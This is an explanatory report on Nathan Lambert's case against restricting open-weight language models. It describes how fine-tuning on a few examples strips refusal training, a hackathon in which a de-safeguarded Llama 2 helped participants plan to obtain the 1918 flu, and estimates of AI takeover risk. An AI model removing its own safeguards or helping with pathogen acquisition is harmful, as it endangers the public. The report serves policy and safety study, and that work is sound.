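# Nathan Lambert's case against restricting open-weight AI models on safety grounds

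## Open-weight models, the safety case for restricting them, and Nathan Lambert

An open-weight AI model is a trained model that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have released language models this way since 2023, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers. Some researchers who worry about catastrophic misuse want law or industry practice to limit which models developers may publish. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued against such limits since 2023.

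### Open, fully open and closed models

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the predictions get closer to real text. Whatever the model learns about grammar, virology, or when to decline a request is stored in the weights. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with the file and sufficient hardware can run the model.

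Llama 2 is an open-weight model. Meta published its weights but not its training data. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can study how it was made or rebuild it. One example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The software developer Simon Willison noted in 2025 that Ai2 releases its Olmo models with the full training data, the training process and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Outsiders can send text to the company's servers and get text back, but they never hold the weights.

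In a guest lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert made the same distinctions, though he reserves the term "open source" for what this report calls fully open models. He treats openness as a matter of degree. For instance, Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, and many developers attach licences with conditions, such as a separate agreement for companies above a certain revenue. His *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) adds that the cost of running a model also affects how open it is in practice. These differences matter less to the safety argument, which concerns the weights and depends little on whether a developer also publishes the data.

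Having the weights matters so much because it allows people to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to its own records, but someone can also use it to undo what the developer did to make the model safe.

### The case for restriction in 2023

By autumn 2023, the argument for withholding the weights of powerful models had a fairly settled form with four premises.

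1. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. Copies remain on machines it knows nothing about, whatever it later learns about the model's dangers.
2. Nobody can monitor how people use them. The developer of a closed model can read requests and shut an account, but a person running a model at home leaves no trace with the developer.
3. Users can remove the safety training, the stage (usually late in development) that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.
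4. Future models may help people do grave harm that they could not manage with the tools they already have.

If all four premises hold, a developer who publishes a sufficiently capable model permanently gives its full abilities to everyone, including the few who want to kill a great many people. It follows almost directly from publishing a model as a file that the developer can't recall it or monitor its use. Whether users can strip out safety training is an empirical question that a small team could test in 2023. Most of the disagreement is about the premise on future models, which is a forecast.

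A group largely from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried to supply evidence. In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* The paper describes a hackathon whose organisers told participants to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which scientists have reconstructed. Participants made no secret of their pretended malicious intentions when they typed requests into two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 side by side, "Base" and "Spicy". The team had fine-tuned the Spicy version to remove its refusals, and it helped participants devise plans for getting the virus.

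From this, Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models are. They suggested laws that would hold developers liable when misuse of released weights causes more than a set level of damage.

Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of theirs at SecureBio, liked much of the work but criticized the structure of its whole argument. In *Public Weights?*, a personal post of 1 November 2023, he wrote that the preprint was undecided between two claims. One is that publishing weights is dangerous because others can then easily remove the safeguards. The other is that current models, once stripped of their safeguards, already help people get the key information for causing a pandemic.

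Kaufman thought the preprint established the claim about safeguards pretty well, and he gave a reason to expect it to hold for other models too. By his account, developers teach a model to refuse mainly by training it on many examples of harmful requests being refused. Further training on examples of such requests being answered reverses this, and better refusal training does not prevent it. The resulting model shares any knowledge it contains. This claim is narrower than "no matter how robustly safeguarded", since fine-tuning away refusals does not by itself give a model knowledge it never had.

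Kaufman did not think the hackathon supported the claim about present danger. He pointed out that if the team only wanted to know whether the modified model was willing and able to answer questions about bioweapons, they could have asked it. Instead, they gave people an hour to get the model to walk them through the whole process, which looks like an attempt to measure how much the model helps. That measurement needs a comparison group working without a language model, and the hackathon had none. Kaufman wanted a follow-up with one, but added that even this would leave something out, since outside a hackathon a determined person can take a biology class, read textbooks or pay an expert. He guessed that people without a model would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market he cited put the chance of that at only 17%.

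So the experiment is decent evidence for the third premise and weak evidence for the fourth, at least as of 2023. Kaufman did not think the case for concern depended on what models could do in 2023. He argued that instructions for making infectious 1918 flu were already scattered across the internet, and that most people lacked someone to put them together. An experienced virologist on call could do that, partly by coaching the person and partly by showing how to dupe others into doing some of the steps. He expected very good public models within a few years, at which point anyone with a good graphics processor could have "their own personal amoral virologist advisor". *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a later paper by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, supports part of this argument. It compared safeguarded and modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters,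 on biochemical and cyber capabilities, and found that the gap between the two versions widened as the models got larger. Whether a higher score on such tests translates into a working pathogen is a separate, long dispute.

Kaufman reached this conclusion reluctantly. He wrote that open models were only beginning to give people broad access to a transformative technology, and that it would be a massive loss if everyone had to go through a few heavily regulated and cautious organisations. But he could not see how to avoid both that outcome and widespread destruction unless someone worked out how to build safeguards that users cannot trivially remove. Although his post does not mention Lambert, it is a useful contrast because Kaufman shares much of Lambert's view of the value of openness and still comes down on the other side.

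### Nathan Lambert

By his own account in *Farewell Ai2* (2026), Lambert arrived at Berkeley in August 2017 to do a doctorate on microscopic mechanical devices, then decided he should work on AI. He asked two of the university's best-known AI professors to advise him, but they declined. He got into the field another way, finished his doctorate in 2022, and that May joined Hugging Face, whose website hosts a large share of the world's openly released models. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote an explanation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. The piece went viral, and Hugging Face had him form a team to work on RLHF.

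He moved to Ai2 on 30 October 2023; *Why I build open language models* marked his first anniversary there on that day in 2024. He therefore wrote his earliest posts on open models and safety before Ai2 employed him to build any. He wrote the June 2023 post while at Hugging Face, and probably also the October post *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, in which he called safety training in released weights a "hollow approach" that protects companies from liability and does little against malicious users. He did not adopt the view along with the Ai2 job, but he was not disinterested before it either, as Hugging Face's business also depends on people sharing models.

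At Ai2 he worked on post-training, which covers everything a developer does to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Lawfare lists him as a post-training lead there. He played a modest part in the first OLMo model, released in early 2024, and says he "squeaked onto the papers". He contributed much more to Tülu 3, a late 2024 project that took Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to post-train it better than Meta had, and then to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. He regards these models more as research infrastructure than as products, since other scientists can use them to study specific questions about how training works. He left Ai2 in June 2026. By November he was introducing himself as executive director of Trillium Labs, in the Cornell talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026). *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), from the same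 month, describes Trillium Labs as his new post-training non-profit.

In the Harvard lecture, Lambert sorted supporters of open models into camps: investors and companies with a commercial interest, people who fear concentrated power, people who value freedom for its own sake, and people who care about scientific progress and understanding. He placed himself in the last camp. He also said that one of his reasons for building open models was that it was a distinctive career path for someone who had not been an AI insider.

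Lambert began closer to the safety camp than his later reputation might suggest. On 7 June 2023 he published *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* in Interconnects. The title draws on terms from Anthropic's research, in which a model is helpful if it does what the user wants and harmless if it avoids doing damage. Lambert observed that open developers were competing on public leaderboards that measured only helpfulness, and that a model that gets better at answering requests also gets better at producing harm unless someone prevents it. Hardware requirements were also falling quickly. At the start of 2023 many consumer graphics cards could handle only a model of 7 billion parameters, and he thought that by 2024 the same card might fine-tune one of 65 billion.

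Lambert wrote that "real harms" already followed when developers released capable models with no guardrails, even if the press had not noticed them. His evidence was thin but concrete. He cited users of the message board 4chan who were harassing people who tried to block such uses. He also described a practice that Gopal and colleagues took further a few months later. Many training datasets contained stock refusals, and open developers were deleting these to make what they called "uncensored" models, some of which then scored better on tests of helpfulness. Lambert saw the engineering logic, because Anthropic also made a model helpful first and harmless afterwards, but the open developers had so far done only the first step.

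Lambert called for testing and did not propose that developers withhold their weights. He wanted open developers to start red-teaming, which means deliberately prompting a model to produce harmful or unexpected outputs, and he wanted leaderboards to add some evaluation of bias, fairness or alignment. Ideally, this would produce a scorecard that every model could pass, so that developers would not have to compete for first place. He suggested that Hugging Face might offer RLHF as a service to make models safer before developers uploaded them, though he admitted that this was technically hard and that he did not know who would pay for it.

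Lambert also had quite different harms in mind from SecureBio. He distinguished between red-teaming for capabilities that could let a model run wild in society and red-teaming for biased or hurtful statements, and he judged that open models mostly needed the latter. A testing norm is a sensible response to abusive chatbot output, because each developer who adopts it reduces the total, but it does much less to prevent a pandemic, which one unsafeguarded model and one determined user may be enough to cause. A reader made a similar objection, that anyone who disliked the tests would host their models elsewhere. In the comments on Interconnects (2023), Lambert replied that the aim was to build community norms, that some regulation might eventually prevent the most predictable harms, and that "small wins are still wins".

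Over the following year, his emphasis moved from the gap in open models' safety to their benefits. In the anniversary post, Lambert conceded that there were clearly issues with releasing some types of AI model, and said that image generators in particular probably needed narrow regulation. But he holds that the safety arguments do not justify limits on releasing the weights of language models, and that openness helps research and helps make AI safer.

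## Removable safeguards and who should be held responsible

In his October 2023 Interconnects post *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, Lambert wrote that developers do most of their safety work after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He estimated that this later work uses thousands of times less computation than pretraining, and he expected people to be able to undo safety training as long as that gap lasts. Research he cited had found that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples could remove most of the safeguards from Llama 2's chat model and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service.

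Lambert compared safeguards on a language model to content moderation on a social network, because both protect a company from blame for what it serves to the public. Meta needs them in its own products and in the versions of Llama that its cloud partners sell. Once somebody else fine-tunes the weights, Meta no longer endorses or supports the result, and the modifier has to find computers to run it on and people to use it. Lambert concluded that Meta should be liable only for its own version, and that whoever modifies and deploys the model should be liable for the modified one. He thought Meta should keep including safeguards for its own protection, but he no longer much cared whether open weights had them, because what matters "happens downstream".

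The fine-tuning result was therefore a bigger problem for OpenAI than for Meta. OpenAI's customers fine-tune and run their models on OpenAI's machines, so the company remains responsible and has to police whatever they build.

Safety-minded writers take the same fact as a reason not to release. The SecureBio group did so in 2023, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, did so more bluntly in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He was criticising an open letter in favour of open weights, signed by Nvidia's chief executive and many companies, not Lambert. He granted that some people may think a release is worth the danger, and that models had become dangerous to release at a higher level of capability than he expected. But he thought open models would probably match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic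 model with exceptional hacking ability, within a year. In his view, society could then either patch enough software in time or suffer the damage, and there was no prospect of making the open models themselves safe.

Both men accept that safeguards are removable, so that fact can't settle their disagreement. It does imply that anyone judging a release should assess what the model can do without its safety training. Lambert's conclusion holds if the stripped model mostly causes harms that courts can deal with afterwards, by finding the people or companies responsible and making them pay. That is plausible for a business selling an abusive chatbot, but much less so for someone planning mass murder, who does not fear a lawsuit and could never cover the damages. Lambert partly acknowledged that his conclusion depends on the kind of harm involved when he wrote in 2023 that defences would lack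 proper motivation until specific capabilities "are known to be an actual risk".

Mowshowitz's argument also depends on further premises. The model must be able to do catastrophic harm once its safeguards are removed, and defenders must be too slow to prevent it. Withholding the weights helps only if other developers don't publish an equally capable model soon afterwards.

Lambert's account of responsibility has a problem. The easier it is to remove safeguards, the more predictable it is that somebody will, and we often hold a manufacturer partly responsible for misuse it could foresee. The ease of removal that makes safeguards look pointless therefore also makes it harder for the publisher to disclaim responsibility for the misuse. In practice, passing responsibility downstream works best when there is one identifiable party to hold responsible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI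 Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Lambert wrote that showing safety can be built into pretraining without reducing helpfulness would be about ten times more astonishing than any demonstration that safety fine-tuning can be subverted. Building safety into pretraining would reverse the usual order of work, in which helpfulness comes first.

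Less than two years later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) partly achieved this in *Deep Ignorance*. They tested pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the data before a model is first trained, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing material.

The team used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.42% of the main training set. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed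 to train a model. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for dangerous biological knowledge. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. They also prepared 1,076 questions in a format where the model never saw the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

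The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, with no harmful intent, quickly broke the added safeguards that the team used for comparison, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

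This counts against Lambert's explanation that safeguards fail because developers use so little computation on them. The filter also took little computation, yet it lasted more than ten times longer. The important factor seems to be whether the model learned the material in the first place.

Still, it is not quite the result that Lambert thought would be astonishing, because he was writing about harmlessness, which includes a disposition to decline harmful requests. Filtering out biology papers does not create that disposition, and a filtered model may well try to help and get the answer wrong. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss other groups' attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made models less robust to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness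 to comply.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Their models were small, handled only text and lagged behind other open models of similar size. The filtered models could also use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. Adding a second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers note that a model probably adds little where a person could have searched for the same passage. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is also not a great deal in absolute terms, since someone able to run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands. They think assembling good data may be harder. The public questions and their accompanying documents, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data, cost over $200,000 to make.

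Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, described what was still unknown about filtering training data. A larger model might infer the filtered-out facts from harmless ones, or need more extensive filtering because it learns more from each example. Nobody had tested whether a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge but has a search tool does worse on complex real tasks than one that has it. One attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, had proved ineffective. It was also unclear whether filtering could limit offensive hacking at all without damaging the closely related skills that defenders need. As far as the group knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

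Mowshowitz's claim that "nothing can fix this" looks too strong for specialised biological knowledge, at least in small models. Nobody has yet shown a comparable fix for hacking, his main near-term worry.

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, tried to base a release policy on this uncertain evidence. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company agreed with Lambert's 2023 view that refusals are not a durable safeguard. It therefore fine-tuned versions of its own models to comply with harmful requests and tested those. These versions gave no help on biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open models offered. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

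For more dangerous models, it proposes widening access in stages, from a small group using a monitored service, through general availability and hosted fine-tuning, to open weights if the evidence supports it. Lambert had thought hosted fine-tuning awkward for OpenAI, but its appeal here is that the provider keeps control and can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. The proposal doesn't settle what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, which is where most of the disagreement would be.

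In his September 2026 reading list, Lambert recommends the piece as a clear account of how to release powerful open models while taking safety seriously. He may not agree with every part of it, but the policy is some way from his 2023 position because it allows a developer to withhold weights based on what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. The policy leaves that decision to the developer, however, and Lambert has objected more sharply to legislation.

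### SB 1047

His main target in 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, assess their models before release, and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for instance from a weapon or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

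Lambert argued in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, published in mid-July, that governments should regulate developers only for known harms that come from the model itself, and otherwise regulate the systems that deploy it. A product like ChatGPT has many components besides its core model, so a company facing rules about "models" can rearrange the parts, while people who work with open models have only the model. Lambert also expected that most harm so far had come from closed systems, and warned that slowing American open models would favour China.

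He was right that the bill regulated models, but legislators had foreseen part of the evasion he described. The text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered on 18 June also covered a large model combined with other software. A company could still have avoided regulation by linking several smaller models, none above the threshold.

A larger gap in his alternative is that a regulator can inspect a company that deploys a system, but not everyone who runs a modified model at home. Mowshowitz made a version of this point in 2026 about a later federal bill, arguing that a law cannot both let anyone publish any open model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risk.

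Lambert's most serious objection concerned derivative models. He wrote that developers who published weights above the threshold would "in some manner" be liable for harm caused by later versions, and would become even warier of publishing. The bill's text largely supports him. The June version required the original developer to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm from both its own model and derivatives. "Derivatives" included unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned by others with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, describes essentially the same definition after the amendments of 3 July, so that definition was in the bill when Lambert wrote.

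That line was very high for modifiers, at almost a third of the computation needed to bring a model under the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis strongly favoured the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under any fine-tuning below it. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for the training of GPT-4. By those figures, a modifier could start changing a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth of its original training data. Anyone who removed the safeguards would stay far below the line, and the original developer would remain responsible for guarding against the result. Lambert had proposed nearly the opposite rule in 2023, based on the same fact about fine-tuning.

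However, the duty was narrower than "liable for harms" suggests. It covered only critical harms, and the text specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. The requirement that developers be able to shut down their models applied only to copies they controlled. This limit is relevant to an objection from House Science Committee Democrats, who shared Lambert's fear that developers would stop releasing open models and also opposed "kill switches". By the committee's account, downloaded models would not have contained kill switches.

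Wiener promised language clarifying that open-source developers would not be held responsible for substantially fine-tuned models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. He also told Lawfare that the bill created no new risk of liability, because people can already sue AI developers. He was replying to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in open-source AI companies, not to Lambert. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered that existing liability is limited, since contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial loss.

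In August, legislators weakened the required standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. They also added a spending test, under which anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not count as a developer. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, presented this as more protection for open-source models. The test did protect people who modify those models, but a company that published its weights would be as responsible as before for cheap modifications, including those that remove safety training.

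Mowshowitz insisted in 2026 that the bill would not have meaningfully restricted open models. That was true in July 2024, when, according to Foley & Lardner, no available model was large enough for the bill to cover. His claim is harder to reconcile with his own view that no safeguard can make a sufficiently capable open model safe. If that view is right, the bill's ban on releasing models whose derivatives pose an unreasonable risk would eventually have kept such models closed. Supporters could reasonably call that the bill's purpose, but then Lambert had reason to see the bill as a restriction on open weights.

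### The compute threshold

The July text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, a definition that another law firm, Orrick (2024), was still quoting on 19 July. Lambert called the addition of the cost test "much more reasonable" but distrusted the approach overall. He argued that operations are hard to count because data centres run well below their theoretical capacity. Developers facing a limit on training can also use more computation when the model answers, train more efficiently, or connect several specialised models. Distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one, was already weakening the link between size and ability.

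These are good reasons to think that a threshold will miss dangerous models. Legislators had tried to deal with that in an earlier version of the bill, which also covered models expected to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024, however they were trained, as Mowshowitz recorded in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. They dropped that clause when they added the cost test. Lambert welcomed the change, which spared smaller developers but also made the bill more vulnerable to his criticism.

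He also complained that unelected officials would decide which models developers had to report, which was partly right. From 2027, a new state body could have changed the threshold number of operations by regulation. Its board would have had five appointees, including one from the open-source community. The body could not have changed the $100 million floor, and the statute fixed both figures until 2027.

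Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner report that he raised concerns about which models it covered, which is closer to Lambert's complaint about thresholds than to his complaint about derivative models. Newsom then convened a working group on the most advanced models, and Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025.

### What Lambert would regulate instead

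Lambert ended the July post with his own proposals. He wanted major investment in fighting AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual deepfakes, with action on models, data and distribution. He favoured watermarking human-made content, since there would be too much AI content to mark, and laws requiring companies to store personal data safely and delete it on request. He also wanted public infrastructure to give researchers access to the most advanced models, so that the laboratories would not decide who got access.

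A reader asked in the comments how these ideas could work with open weights, since rules on deepfakes, watermarking and deletion all seemed impossible to enforce against someone who has the weights and does not go through a company's service. The reader also asked whether Lambert meant the rules to bind only end users.

The objection does not apply to the watermarking proposal, which concerns human-made content and requires nothing of people who run models. It is stronger against a data deletion requirement. A developer can remove someone's data before training, but after publishing the weights it cannot remove memorised data from copies other people have downloaded. A deletion law would therefore have to bind developers before release. That fits Lambert's principle reasonably well, because leaked personal data is a harm that comes from the model itself.

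Deepfakes, the first item on Lambert's list, are the hardest case for him. A law can punish those who make and share them, and platforms can take them down, but Lambert also wanted action on the models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Someone other than the original developer made those modifications, and punishing users has evidently not been enough to stop them. Responsibility for deepfakes therefore cannot lie entirely with people who act after a model is released.

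## How much danger open weights add

Modified image generators already cause visible harm, so people mostly argue about the remedy. For pandemics and cyberattacks, people also disagree about how much harm open weights would add. Lambert's opposition to restrictions depends a good deal on his view that open weights would add little.

The harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including closed models, is usually called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) based a method for assessing misuse on it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, lists the method's six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, works out how much risk exists without open models, identifies the defences that already deal with it, gathers evidence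 about what the weights add, considers how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. In the case of phishing, criminals already write convincing emails and mail providers already filter them, so an assessor should estimate the extra fraud that gets through rather than count how many fraudulent emails a model can write.

### When knowledge is a small part of the problem

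Critics of the 2023 biosecurity papers, including the SecureBio preprint, applied the same reasoning to weapons. They wanted evidence that a model supplies information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is what stops people from making weapons. Governments do not censor atomic physics textbooks, for example, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting refined uranium.

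If 99.9% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon lies in practical work, such as obtaining materials, growing enough of the agent and testing it, then a model that supplies all the necessary knowledge removes only the remaining 0.1%. If that estimate is roughly right, bioweapons are a poor reason to restrict open models.

The percentages are invented to show the logic, which holds only if a project's difficulty is the sum of the difficulty of its steps. In that case, a model that saves one day of a thousand-day project hardly matters. But suppose a thousand people have both the laboratory skill and the wish to do harm, and only ten of them could work out a viable plan. A model that gives everyone the plan multiplies the number of capable attackers by a hundred, even if planning takes one day in a thousand. The number of people stuck at a step is therefore more informative than the step's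 share of the effort. Perhaps few are stuck at planning, since someone with that much laboratory skill can probably read the papers too. A model might also help with the other 99.9% of the work, for example by finding out why an experiment failed, which is the coaching role that Kaufman feared.

In the long online argument that followed, several people objected that the critics were attacking a claim about current models, when the serious worry was about future ones. One of the SecureBio preprint's authors accepted the criticism about the missing comparison group but stood by the concern about future models. The critics answered that the papers switched between present and future when convenient, making factual claims about models indefinitely far off but recommending policies that would start soon.

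Even a supporter of open models thought "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument, because AI is getting more useful for most things and bioweapons are unlikely to be an exception. They also pointed out that electric lighting and paper are useful to a weapons laboratory, and wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than with everything else. Someone else thought this was the wrong comparison and asked whether a given kind of model helps attackers more than defenders. That seems like the better test, because a tool can help everyone equally and still leave defenders worse off.

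Others said that people in biosecurity hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. This is plausible, but outsiders are being asked to support laws based on evidence they cannot check.

### Whether the fears "have been disproven"

Lambert went beyond calling the evidence weak in his October 2024 anniversary post on Interconnects, where he wrote that many of the risks that "experts" (his quotation marks) had expected open models to spread, including disinformation, biosecurity risks and phishing scams, "have been disproven". In a footnote, he made an exception for image generators and said he was glad not to be working on them.

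A reader who had used Ai2's models in research, and who agreed that the benefits of open models clearly outweighed the risks at the time, corrected Lambert in the comments. The reader wrote that the paper Lambert had cited showed only that existing work was insufficient to prove that the risks exist. Good open models had been available for about a year, and it would take years to learn all the ways people could use them. Someone might fine-tune the largest Llama 3 model, attach a synthetic voice, and find that it was excellent at defrauding people by phone. Nobody would know until it happened or until a team tried it and failed. The reader added that teams had tried and failed for some uses, including biological ones, so Lambert's claim had some support.

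The reader's description fits what Kapoor and colleagues found. They judged current research insufficient to characterise how much risk open models add, beyond existing technology, for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also said their framework helps explain why this marginal risk is low in some cases. Their findings support demanding better evidence before legislators act, which is a respectable position and much of what Lambert needs, but they don't support the word "disproven".

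A lack of evidence for a harm is a reason to doubt it only if we would probably have found evidence had the harm been real. The SecureBio hackathon, for instance, could not have shown whether Llama 2 was harmless or dangerous. Waiting to see whether a rare event happens has a similar weakness. If open models had a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, there would still be about a 99% chance of ten years without one. That outcome would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the 0.1% estimate was right.

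Phishing happens constantly and its victims complain, so someone would probably have noticed if open models had caused a great surge in successful fraud. Lambert's claim is therefore most defensible for the common harms on his list and weakest for biosecurity, where a single event could outweigh everything else.

### An estimate in deaths

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quantified the risk of such an event in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post that does not address Lambert. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Its main concern was biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models with that ability would kill around 100,000 people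 a year in expectation. This figure averages many years with no deaths and a rare year with millions.

Greenblatt's estimate has two main inputs. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open models at this level would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, or some allowance for pandemics deadlier than COVID. Greenblatt does say that rare, extreme cases account for much of the total harm. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings in the United States. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are, though he understands it to be similar to those of relevant experts.

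One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another observed that terrorists already have plenty of cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk a lot, but thought it was hard to be confident that there wouldn't be a few attempts, which would be enough to support such a low estimate.

Greenblatt's estimate also depends on comparing the release with a world where nobody publishes the weights of such a model and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with bioweapons. But he notes that in 2025 companies were selling access, without such safeguards, to several closed models that beat expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. He thought it quite plausible that one of these models could give substantial help, and put the chance at perhaps 35% for OpenAI's o3. An open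 model adds less danger where an attacker can already get that help from a closed one, so his figure is better read as the harm open weights would add if closed models had those safeguards.

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million and estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that publishing the weights would add that much ordinary economic benefit beyond what selling access to the same model would provide.

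Even so, he concluded that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He thinks open weights help outside researchers work on AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. In his view, both make AI systems less likely to escape human control and take power. He puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, from this and other causes. For a population of eight billion, that is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open releases that caused 100,000 deaths would therefore prevent as many as it caused if it reduced the larger toll by about one part in 16,000.

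Almost any safety benefit would meet that threshold, so the conclusion depends mostly on his view of the larger risk. He gave little argument for the size of the benefit, and said the trade would probably not be worth it for someone who expected society to handle later risks reasonably well. He also thought the benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Lambert would find it hard to use this defence. On 9 October 2026 he published a post on Interconnects titled *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, and someone who expects less from future AI has less reason to accept deaths now to make it safer.

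Greenblatt did not recommend such releases, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thought a company that made one on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he also advised people worried mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them. He expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could speed up AI research by perhaps 50%, copy themselves and survive without human help, or substantially accelerate the design of new bioweapons.

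He also thought that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thought better screening by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of it, at least while models help amateurs make known pathogens rather than help experts design new ones. The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights therefore depends partly on society's other defences, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include a step on them.

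### The lag and the cost of running a model

Forecasts about hacking have been tested much sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners, who would use it to secure important software. Some people argued that the world's software would not be ready by the time an open model matched Mythos. Lambert replied within days in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on Interconnects.

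Lambert said open models reproduce a closed laboratory's capabilities 6 to 18 months later. He called this delay "a total blessing" because it lets society watch what the most advanced systems do before everyone has them. He expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, but he was less sure about hacking. He guessed that hacking skill comes mostly from being very good at coding, which developers can teach with public data.

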